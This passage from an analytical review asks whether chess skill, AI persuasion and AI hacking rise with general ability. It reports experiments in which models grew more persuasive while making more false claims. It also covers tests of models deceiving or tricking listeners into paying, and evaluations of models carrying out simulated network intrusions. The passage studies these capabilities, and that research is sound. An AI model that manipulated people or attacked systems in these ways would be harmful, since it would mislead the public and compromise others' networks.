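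Ericsson (2016) replied that his critics had counted the wrong kinds of practice. He pointed out that their later review of sports left out two estimates of the correlation between performance and individual training led by a coach, 0.87 and 0.92. These correlations are very high, but they come from comparing separate groups of athletes, and leaving out the people in between can inflate a correlation.

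It is fair to ask studies to count only good practice. But the more narrowly deliberate practice is defined, the harder the deliberate practice view is to refute, and if only practice that worked counts as deliberate, no result could refute it. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, question whether the view is still a testable theory.

Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found in 2007 that some chess players had reached master level after little more than 3,000 hours of practice, while others had needed over 23,000. Something other than hours of practice must account for such a wide gap, which is hard to reconcile with the strong view that practice alone explains expertise.

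### Ability and practice in chess

Chess is the best field for studying what else expertise depends on, because players have an objective rating. According to ChessBase's *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*, average club players have about 1,600 points on the Elo scale, experts at least 2,000 and grandmasters 2,500 or more.

Burgoyne and colleagues combined 19 studies with a total of 1,779 participants. Chess skill had a correlation of 0.24 with fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and correlations of 0.22 to 0.25 with knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. Each of these abilities therefore explains about 5% to 6% of the variance in chess skill. The correlation was higher for numerical ability, at 0.35, and only 0.13 for visuospatial ability, which many people would expect to matter most.

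For full IQ tests, the average correlation was just 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.38. One group of elite young players, with a correlation of −0.51, lowered the average. Without that group, the average is 0.24.

The meta-analysis also tested Ericsson's prediction that the link with ability fades as players get stronger:

| Comparison | Correlation of fluid reasoning with chess skill | Is the difference significant? |
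|---|---|---|
| Unranked and ranked players | 0.32 and 0.14 | Yes |
| Young people and adults | 0.32 and 0.11 | Yes |
| Samples averaging below 2,000 points and those at 2,000 or above | 0.10 and −0.10 | No |

The results appear to support Ericsson, but they don't show whether age or skill makes the difference, because all the adults were ranked and most of the young people weren't. The measure of skill also differed, since ranked players had a rating and nearly all unranked players took a chess test.

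Range restriction also matters here, because the ratings in these samples had an average standard deviation of 148 points, compared with 200 for the rating system as a whole. If the unranked samples covered the full spread of skill, this restriction alone would reduce a correlation of 0.32 to about 0.24. The correlation for ranked players was lower still, at 0.14, but its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.25, so the remaining difference could be mostly chance. There is therefore some evidence that the link weakens among ranked players, but not much.

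The link between general intelligence and performance may fade with experience in some tasks but not in others. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that experience can replace reasoning in chess but not in sight-reading music, where the next bar is always new. They also cite research in which general mental ability predicted job performance as well among experienced workers as among less experienced ones.

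*The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development* (Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues, 2019) followed 90 Austrian chess players to see how ability and practice combine over a career, which a correlation at one moment can't show. More intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age. Numerical intelligence helped most, as it had in the meta-analysis. The University of Graz's *Wer gewinnt das Spiel der Könige* stresses that intelligence was no substitute for practice.

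If ability makes each hour of practice more productive, there is no correct way to divide the credit for skill between the two. Suppose one player gains 100 points for every thousand games and another gains 150. They are 50 points apart after a thousand games and 200 apart after four thousand. The gap comes from their difference in ability, but it wouldn't exist if neither had played. In this pattern, ability also matters more as practice accumulates, which is the opposite of what Ericsson predicted. Real gains eventually level off, and evidence from 90 players in one country isn't conclusive. But following the same people through their careers is a better test than comparing weak players with strong ones.

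### Early stars and adult champions

If ability speeds up learning, one might expect the fastest young learners to become the best adults. Mostly they don't, according to Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*. Their review in *Science* covers 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, composers and chess players. (Hambrick and Macnamara are co-authors of this review as well as of the chess meta-analysis, so these are not independent teams.)

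Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82% never did so as adults. Of the adult internationals, 72% had not competed at that level as juniors. To combine the two figures, Güllich and colleagues divide the number of people in both groups by the number in either:

overlap = p / (1 + p(1 − q)/q)

Eighteen percent of early stars succeed as adults, and 28% of adult stars were early stars. The two groups overlap by about 12%, so nearly 90% of the people in them belong to only one. The overlap between the world's top ten under-14 chess players and the top ten adults is about the same.

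Early success still matters, since the same review reports that junior internationals have 49 times the odds of other athletes of reaching the adult international level. Most adult internationals were not junior internationals because there are so few junior internationals. For example, if 1,000 of 100,000 athletes compete internationally as juniors, and 180 of these go on to make up 28% of the adult internationals, another 463 must come from the remaining 99,000. A junior international then has an 18% chance of becoming an adult international, while any other athlete has less than a 0.5% chance.

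An early start and the most hours in one discipline may not produce the best performers. Chess players who ranked in the world's top three over the past decade had peak ratings 48 points higher on average than those ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 their ratings had been 62 points lower. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry started more slowly, measured by citations, than nominees who never won. World-class athletes had practised their main sport less than national-class athletes had, and had practised other sports more, typically two others over nine years.

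Selection may explain some of this. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes the researcher Michel Nivard, who argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the whole population and that looking only at elites reverses the relation. Elites include people who were outstanding early, people who improved a great deal later, and a few who fit both descriptions. Among them, a weak early record is a sign of strong later improvement, because the person would not otherwise have reached the elite.

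Güllich and colleagues anticipated the general objection and answered that range restriction could weaken a relation but wouldn't turn it negative. This is correct in the simplest case, where membership of the group depends only on adult performance and the relation is a straight line with normal scatter, but not for every kind of selection. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, uses simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics to show that selection alone can weaken or reverse such patterns, depending on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

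Some of the samples are also tiny. The chess comparison is between groups of 15 and nine players. If the ratings of future stars at 14 have a standard deviation of 120 points, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 50, so a gap of 62 could easily be chance. The finding that most champions weren't child stars is solid, but the claim that a slow start helps isn't well supported.

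### Differences within the top 1% of ability

Researchers can avoid selecting people by their success by choosing them as children and following them into adulthood. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in the 1970s, followed children who scored exceptionally well in mathematics. It gave them the SAT at about 13, several years before most people take it, so that scores could vary even among very able children.

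Differences within this group still predict achievement. A 1992 analysis by Camilla Benbow, one of the project's leaders, compared students within the top 1% of mathematical ability and followed their achievement in mathematics and science from age 13 to 23. Güllich and colleagues include it among the studies in which earlier performance predicts later performance.

This counts against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold. The top 1% covers a wide range of ability. On an IQ scale it begins at about 135, averages 140 and has no upper limit, so the gap between its most and least able members is larger than the gap between its least able members and many people outside the group.

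The results for salary are less impressive. Using data from the same project, Güllich and colleagues report that of the people who were in the top 1% of ability as children or the top 5% of earners as adults, 99% were in only one of the two groups. Because the groups differ in size, that figure would be 80% even if the link were perfect. But it would be just over 99% with no link at all, so exceptional childhood ability seems to be a weak predictor of a very high salary, perhaps because many of these children become academics.

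Samples of experts can miss such effects if they don't include the very best. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* argues that this happens often, and gives two examples in which experts' traits correlated with their skill once the sample included the extreme upper end.

### Whether the general factor weakens at high ability

Even if ability still matters at the top, it may be less general there. In 1927 Spearman suggested that scores on different mental tests correlate less strongly among able people, which psychologists call his "law of diminishing returns". This may be because a serious general weakness, such as poor working memory, holds back every skill, while people without one differ mainly in their interests and training.

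Range restriction makes the hypothesis hard to test. Suppose two tests each have a loading of 0.8 on the general factor at every level of ability. They correlate at 0.64 in the whole population, but at only 0.39 among people in either the top or the bottom half on the factor, even though the factor is just as strong there.

A fair test therefore compares a high group with an equally restricted low group. If the correlation were 0.30 in the top half and 0.48 in the bottom half, that would support Spearman's claim, provided the tests were hard enough to distinguish among the able people. Psychologists have tried this many times with mixed results, partly because of the groups and tests they chose.

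### What each view can claim about elite skill

Supporters of the single-ability view can claim that general ability helps people learn complicated skills, and that having more of it still helps people who are already far above average. They can also claim that a weak correlation among experts doesn't show that ability is unimportant, because most of those experts went through a selection process that favoured it. The chess players with IQ scores in the meta-analysis averaged about 120. But supporters can't claim that ability produces elite skill by itself, or that the most intelligent expert is usually the best one.

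Practice explains about a quarter of the variance in performance in games, while each cognitive ability explains only about 6% of the variance in chess. These figures come from different samples, so their ratio isn't exact, but only a large error would reverse their order. Supporters of the separate-skills view can cite this gap, but it doesn't show that skills are independent of general ability, because people who learn faster also get more out of practice and may practise more because they see results sooner.

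General ability partly predicts how quickly a newcomer to a field will become skilled, but it is a poor predictor of who will be the best after twenty years. The human percentages can't simply be applied to AI systems, because they depend on how much people differ in ability and practice. Nobody lives long enough to practise chess for a million hours, whereas a developer can give one model thousands of times as much practice as another.

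## Whether persuasion rises with general capability

The large benchmark tables contain no test of persuasion, so they can't show how strongly it correlates with the general capability factor. The evidence comes from experiments in which AI models try to change people's minds. The largest of these compared the effect of using a bigger model with the effect of training a model to persuade.

### Bigger models and better-trained ones

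*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about a political issue, discussed the issue with one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The model had instructions to argue for one side. The experiments covered 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

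People's answers can also drift for other reasons, such as having to think about the same question twice. The experiments therefore included a control group that had no persuasive conversation:

persuasive effect = average final agreement after a conversation − average final agreement in the control group

The effect is the difference between the two averages, and it averaged 9.4 percentage points. In a follow-up with GPT-4o a month later, about 40% of the effect remained.

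Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's scale by the computing power used in its initial training. They estimated how much more persuasive a model becomes with ten times as much of it, and compared this with other ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power | 1.59 |
| A hundred times more computing power | 3.19 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
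| Choosing the best of many replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing the best of many replies, developers' own models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are 3.50 points apart, though they are presumably the same size and differ only in their post-training. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a developer would need about 160 times as much computing power to produce the same difference.

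The paper's headline gains, up to 51% from post-training and 27% from prompting, are relative. The instruction to use facts, for instance, raised the effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, a 27% increase. In relative terms, ten times more computing power adds about 17% to the average effect.

The estimate for scale is most reliable for the open models, which the researchers post-trained in the same way. Among these, ten times more computing power added 1.83 points. Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, it added only 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were less persuasive than the March version of GPT-4o, though both are thought to be much larger.

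### How a small model caught up with GPT-4o

The method of choosing among replies is called reward modelling. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive each reply would be. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the listener saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive.

When a version of GPT-4o picked its replies, the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The result shows that a model which writes weak arguments on average also writes some good ones, and that a program can learn to find them. It doesn't show that the small model could pick them out itself.

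Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations had almost no effect (0.26 points, which could be chance). Imitation worked better in a smaller study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), in which 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. Texts from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on persuasive arguments shifted opinions by 0.178 on the study's scale. Texts from GPT-4 shifted them by 0.055, no more than neutral texts did (0.056). The study didn't directly test the difference between the small model and GPT-4, but that difference is about five times its standard error. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and its lack of effect here is odd, because it was persuasive in other experiments.

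Both studies show that training can make a model more persuasive without making it larger, as the separate-skills view would predict.

### More claims and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive models made the most factual claims per conversation. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

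Accuracy mostly fell as persuasiveness rose. Reward modelling lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points in the two Llama models. The share was 12.53 points lower for the March version of GPT-4o than for the August version, and telling the March version to use facts lowered its share from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

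The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

These results separate persuasion from truthfulness more clearly than from general capability. General capability comes from post-training as well as scale. If the March version of GPT-4o was also better at mathematics, coding and science, some of its 3.50 points may have come from a general improvement. The table above therefore compares two ways of improving a model. Separating general capability from persuasive skill would have required benchmark scores for the same models.

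### Newer models and campaign advertisements

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer, more capable models on 19,145 people. The models argued about two American policies, a higher minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, in August 2025, conversations with AI raised the share of people who supported the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 points for AI and 5.9 for a campaign advertisement, though the advertisement figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study. A conversation of several minutes also gets more of a person's attention than a video of 30 to 60 seconds.

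Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability have made models more persuasive, but they don't test this against capability scores. Their data do allow a rough check within model lines. Grok 4 took part in both the August experiment and a second one in November, so it can serve as a fixed point. The table gives the other models' lead over Grok 4, in percentage points:

| Model line | Immigration, August | Immigration, November | Minimum wage, August | Minimum wage, November |
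|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | −1.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

All three lines gained on Grok 4 on both issues, which is weak evidence that persuasion rises from one release to the next. On the minimum wage, each change in the lead over Grok 4 has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and an unusually low result for Grok 4 in November would raise every lead at once. Also, the first experiment used one fixed side per issue, while the second had models argue against whatever the participant believed.

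Grok 4 fits the single-ability view poorly. It had one of the best scores of its time on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, but was the least persuasive of the four models in November.

The instructions affected persuasiveness as much as the choice of model did. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models when told simply to persuade, with an effect of 20.4 points, but the least persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, with an effect of 11.0. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive. Across all models, that instruction made no clear difference, contrary to the 2025 result. No single score for general capability could predict both of GPT-5's rankings.

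### Debate champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with people who persuade for a living or for sport. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The effects are again in percentage points, this time against a control group that chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political:

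| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Of 318 estimates for individual people, none was higher than the average for AI.

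AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising money for Save the Children. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring power over resources, because the money was real. However, all of the conversations were in writing, and canvassers presumably do most of their work by voice.

The AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more in less time. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Under those limits, it was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

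Writing speed has little to do with general capability, since much weaker models also write faster than any human. A weak model would have fewer relevant facts to put in its replies, but an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, could already compete with experienced debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, it won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 of them and came sixth out of the 21 contestants. The contest measured something slightly different from persuasion, because raters judged who had debated better and didn't have to change their own minds.

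Altman's expectation that superhuman persuasion would arrive before superhuman general intelligence therefore looks right for written conversations about policy. But comparisons with humans show how persuasive AI is and give little information about how much persuasion rises with general capability. AI could be more persuasive than people even if the most capable models were no more persuasive than models a year older.

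### Nine tests that disagree

If persuasion is one skill, different tests of it should rank models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, checked this with nine published tests and fifteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. The tests are automated, and another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, plays the listener when a test needs one, so con tricks can be tested without deceiving anyone.

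Seven different models came first on at least one test. One test was too unreliable to analyze further. Among the other eight, the average rank correlation was only 0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50. Random error explains little of this low correlation, because each of the eight gave fairly consistent results when the researchers split its questions in half.

Dementaviciute and colleagues then correlated each ranking with a capability score, as Ren and colleagues had done for safety benchmarks. The score was the average of results on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and IFEval (following instructions), neither of which was used in the persuasion rankings.

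| Test | What the model has to do | Type | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Rational persuasion | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify a choice between two arguments | Rational persuasion | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Rational persuasion | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human text more persuasive | Rational persuasion | 0.58 |
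| MakeMeSay | Get a listener to say a secret word without noticing | Manipulation | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | Rational persuasion | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Trick a listener into donating money | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince a listener of a falsehood | Manipulation | −0.57 |

With fifteen models, chance alone produces a correlation beyond ±0.52 about one time in twenty. Scores on four of the five tests of rational persuasion clearly rise with general capability, and the correlation for the fifth falls just short of that threshold. Of the three manipulation tests, only MakeMeSay shows scores rising with capability, and more capable models do worse on False Claim.

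The models with the most knowledge and skill more likely refused to lie than lacked the ability to lie well, so this result is less reassuring than it first appears.

### Willingness and ability

A model can score zero on a manipulation test because it tried and failed, or because it refused. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every episode of MakeMePay. The main analysis counts each refusal as a failure, so the model's rank on those tests reflects its safety training and doesn't measure how well it could deceive someone.

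Some refusals are harder to spot. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never said no on False Claim, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood it was supposed to defend. A score on such a test is roughly

score = share of tasks attempted × success rate when attempting

GPT-5.6 Sol defended the falsehood in 36% of its paragraphs and convinced the listener with 91% of those. If the corrections never misled anyone, its score would be 0.36 × 0.91, or about 33%. A less able but more compliant model that attempted 88% of the tasks and succeeded at the median rate of 63% would score 55%, well above GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it convinces listeners less often when it tries.

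When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that defended the falsehood, more capable models scored higher on False Claim too, and its average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The ability to deceive may therefore follow general capability fairly well, but be hidden in the full results because willingness to deceive falls as capability rises. This comparison isn't entirely fair either, since a model that declines most of the tasks may have accepted the ones with the most believable falsehoods.

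Leaving out direct refusals on all eight tests raised the tests' average agreement only from 0.25 to 0.34. Indirect refusals on the other tests could explain some of the remaining disagreement, but nobody has counted them.

The distinction between ability and willingness matters for judging danger because willingness is easier to change. Someone who can retrain a model may be able to remove its reluctance, and developers can measure ability by testing a model before its final safety training. Published manipulation scores for released models don't separate ability from willingness, and neither do wider safety assessments. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that newer models had gradually worse safety scores for persuasion and manipulation, but the decline could come from more skill, less reluctance or both.

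### Which part the general factor predicts

The five tests of rational persuasion have an average correlation of 0.56 with one another. By the formula used earlier, a single component would cover at least 65% of the variance in their rankings. For all eight tests, the average correlation is 0.25 and the minimum is only 34%. Rational persuasion could therefore be one skill, but the evidence for a single persuasion skill that includes deception is weak. Even the division into rational persuasion and manipulation is tentative, because Dementaviciute and colleagues tried 18 ways of grouping the tests, and all were indistinguishable from chance after correction for the number of attempts.

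General capability accounts for much of what the rational tests share. Scores on Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlate at 0.56, but at −0.01 after removing the part that capability predicts. In an earlier human study that Dementaviciute and colleagues cite, larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but most of their advantage disappeared when the analysis controlled for two basic qualities, whether a message was coherent and whether it stayed on topic.

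A high general score therefore seems to predict that a model can produce a relevant, well-informed argument, but it is a poor guide to which of several strong models will persuade best. Agreement among the eight tests was 0.35 for the ten weaker models in the comparison and 0.00 for the five strongest. Range restriction explains some of that drop, since the strongest models differ less in capability, and five models is a very small sample. Still, the human experiments suggest the same. GPT-5 went from first to last when the instructions changed, and one round of post-training increased GPT-4o's persuasiveness by more than the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

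Persuasiveness could therefore rise sharply between two models with nearly the same ECI, particularly if a developer trained one of them on records of which replies had changed people's minds. The general factor would not predict that rise. The experiments also don't cover the kinds of persuasion that might bring the most power, such as winning an official's trust over several months or talking an employee into handing over a password. Those depend on a relationship and on a listener with something to lose, which are both absent from a nine-minute chat about the minimum wage.

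## Whether hacking skill rises with general capability

Hacking is easier to test than persuasion, so researchers have comparable results for many models, and these show that hacking skill has risen steeply. It is less clear whether the skill has only risen with general capability or has begun to rise faster.

### How the UK institute measures hacking

Much of the best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. It uses about 95 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill in a small, self-contained system. To estimate how long a human expert would need for each task, AISI timed experts on just over a third of them and relied on expert guesses for the rest.

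AISI calculates a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task it completes 80% of the time, from its success rates on shorter and longer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, which holds back the newest models but keeps the results comparable.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives two estimates of the trend. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold in a year. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Each estimate depends on only a few models, so the revision doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter. The second estimate is fairly stable, though, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months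 when any single model is left out.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, then substantially exceeded both trends. The tasks are too short to measure by how much, since only six take an expert eight hours or more and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, so their true horizons could lie anywhere above the range of the test. AISI considered it unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

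Its other main test is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. The range called "The Last Ones" imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
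| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not stated | 6 of 10 |

The first two rows come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and the others from its May article. (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* cites an earlier AISI report that gives GPT-5.5 only 2 of 10.) With ten attempts per model, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, based on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

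### The same months on the general index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) showed no comparable break in trend over that period. The best score rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, compared with 14 points a year since September 2024.

Hacking can seem to speed up while general capability rises steadily because the two are measured in different units. A time horizon that keeps doubling and an index that rises by a steady number of points can describe the same progress, as in the earlier example of hacking and persuasion scores. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it noted that a five-point gain went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon that METR, a research non-profit, measures on software tasks. At 14 points a year, the ECI gains five points in 4.3 months. A hacking horizon that doubles every 4.7 months is therefore about what we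 would expect from steady ECI growth, and only the jump in April 2026 needs a separate explanation.

Some independent evidence supports that jump. In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). On METR's software tasks, however, Mythos Preview barely changed the trend: AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months without it and 4.0 with it. METR's longest tasks may have been too easy to show a large gain.

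But a model that is ahead of the trend in hacking may be ahead in everything else too. Ruling this out would require subtracting its general score from its hacking score, and Epoch AI notes that the early version of Mythos Preview has no general score. The ECI could also have risen quickly in spring and slowly in summer, which its average pace over 13 months would not show. The index has since jumped as well, rising eight points in little more than two months, from GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2.

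A better test would correlate hacking scores with a general score that excludes hacking, across many models. Across all models since GPT-4o the correlation would surely be high, but release date would inflate it, since newer models tend to score higher on both. The available comparisons among models from the same few months are too small to settle the question. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. On the 32-step range, Mythos Preview ranks above GPT-5.5 if its newer version is used. As with persuasion, the ranking of the strongest models seems to depend on the test.

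### Parts of hacking that moved and parts that did not

Attackers need to find weaknesses in software and then exploit them. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses, but it was less sure that the model was better at finding them.

The evidence on finding weaknesses seems less strong. Bogaart and colleagues report that 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in their software in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to companies that used the model to look for flaws, so part of the increase may come from people searching harder. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, though the maintainers had already run other AI tools on the code.

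The security company Irregular found a similar split between two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which is four points higher on the ECI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on individual tasks rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks. In avoiding detection, it rose only from 51% to 52%. This suggests that general capability doesn't automatically improve the ability to avoid detection, which matters in practice because an intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access before achieving anything.

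### Carry-over from coding, or training for the purpose

Hacking skill may be rising fast because it benefits from training in other skills, above all coding and long agentic tasks. Much of hacking consists of reading code, writing code and trying again after an error. The reinforcement learning experiments described earlier found a fair amount of transfer between coding, mathematics and science, and hacking is closer to coding than either mathematics or science is. The similar doubling times for AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks fit this explanation, as does the fact that two rival developers made the jump in the same month. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* similarly concludes from AISI's results that such skills may be emerging in several leading models as their autonomy, reasoning and coding improve.

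If coding skill alone explained hacking skill, the best coding models should also be the best hackers. In Lee's figures, Claude Fable 5.1 is slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra in software engineering, so it should do at least as well as Astra on the same cyber range under the same conditions. AISI has said it expects to test other developers' models on its hardest range, which would check this directly.

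Developers could also have trained their models on hacking itself. They have a commercial reason to do so, since companies pay for help securing their software, and the training is easier because a model's attempts can be checked automatically. By November 2026 OpenAI had a dedicated security model, GPT-6 Cyber. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI restricted it to approved customers after the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI would have less reason to build such a model if general training already provided all the hacking skill it needed. But the security model might differ from the general one mainly in refusing fewer requests. Outsiders can't tell, because they don't know what either model was trained on.

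Benchmark results may also exaggerate hacking skill if models have read about the flaws being tested. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. The new version may be harder, but a gap that large is a reason to prefer tests on systems that no model has seen.

### Small gains over 32 steps

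The remaining explanation needs no special progress in hacking at all. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, then

chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

For 32 steps, this gives:

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

A rise from 90% to 98% would look unremarkable on a benchmark of single steps, but on the range it would take a model from almost never succeeding to succeeding about half the time.

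AISI's figures fit this formula surprisingly well. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step and complete attacks in 21% of attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which implies 97.6% per step and complete attacks in 46% of attempts. In ten attempts each, Opus 4.6 completed no attacks and Mythos Preview completed three. Both results are lower than expected, but ten attempts are too few to contradict the formula. If the formula is right, the first complete attack on the range required the failure rate per step to fall by about half, from 4.7% to 2.4%.

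If failures occur at a constant rate, halving that rate doubles the length of task a model can do. A doubling corresponds to about five ECI points, or a little over four months of general progress. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out two months apart, so some of the jump remains unexplained, but the jump is much smaller than it looks from the step from zero completions to three.

If this explanation is right, models should also differ less on isolated tasks than on long attacks, and at the easier levels they do. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview solved just over 85% of AISI's "apprentice" tasks, about as many as its rivals, and stood out only over longer sequences. At the expert level, however, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 19 points. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the expert tasks themselves contain several steps, but the gap is substantial.

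Real steps aren't equally hard, and a model can often try again. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. That looks more like one obstacle it couldn't get past than an equal chance of failure at every step.

### A harder network, December 2026

AISI has since built tougher ranges, including "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the protected research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and a model solved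 it the first time AISI used it.

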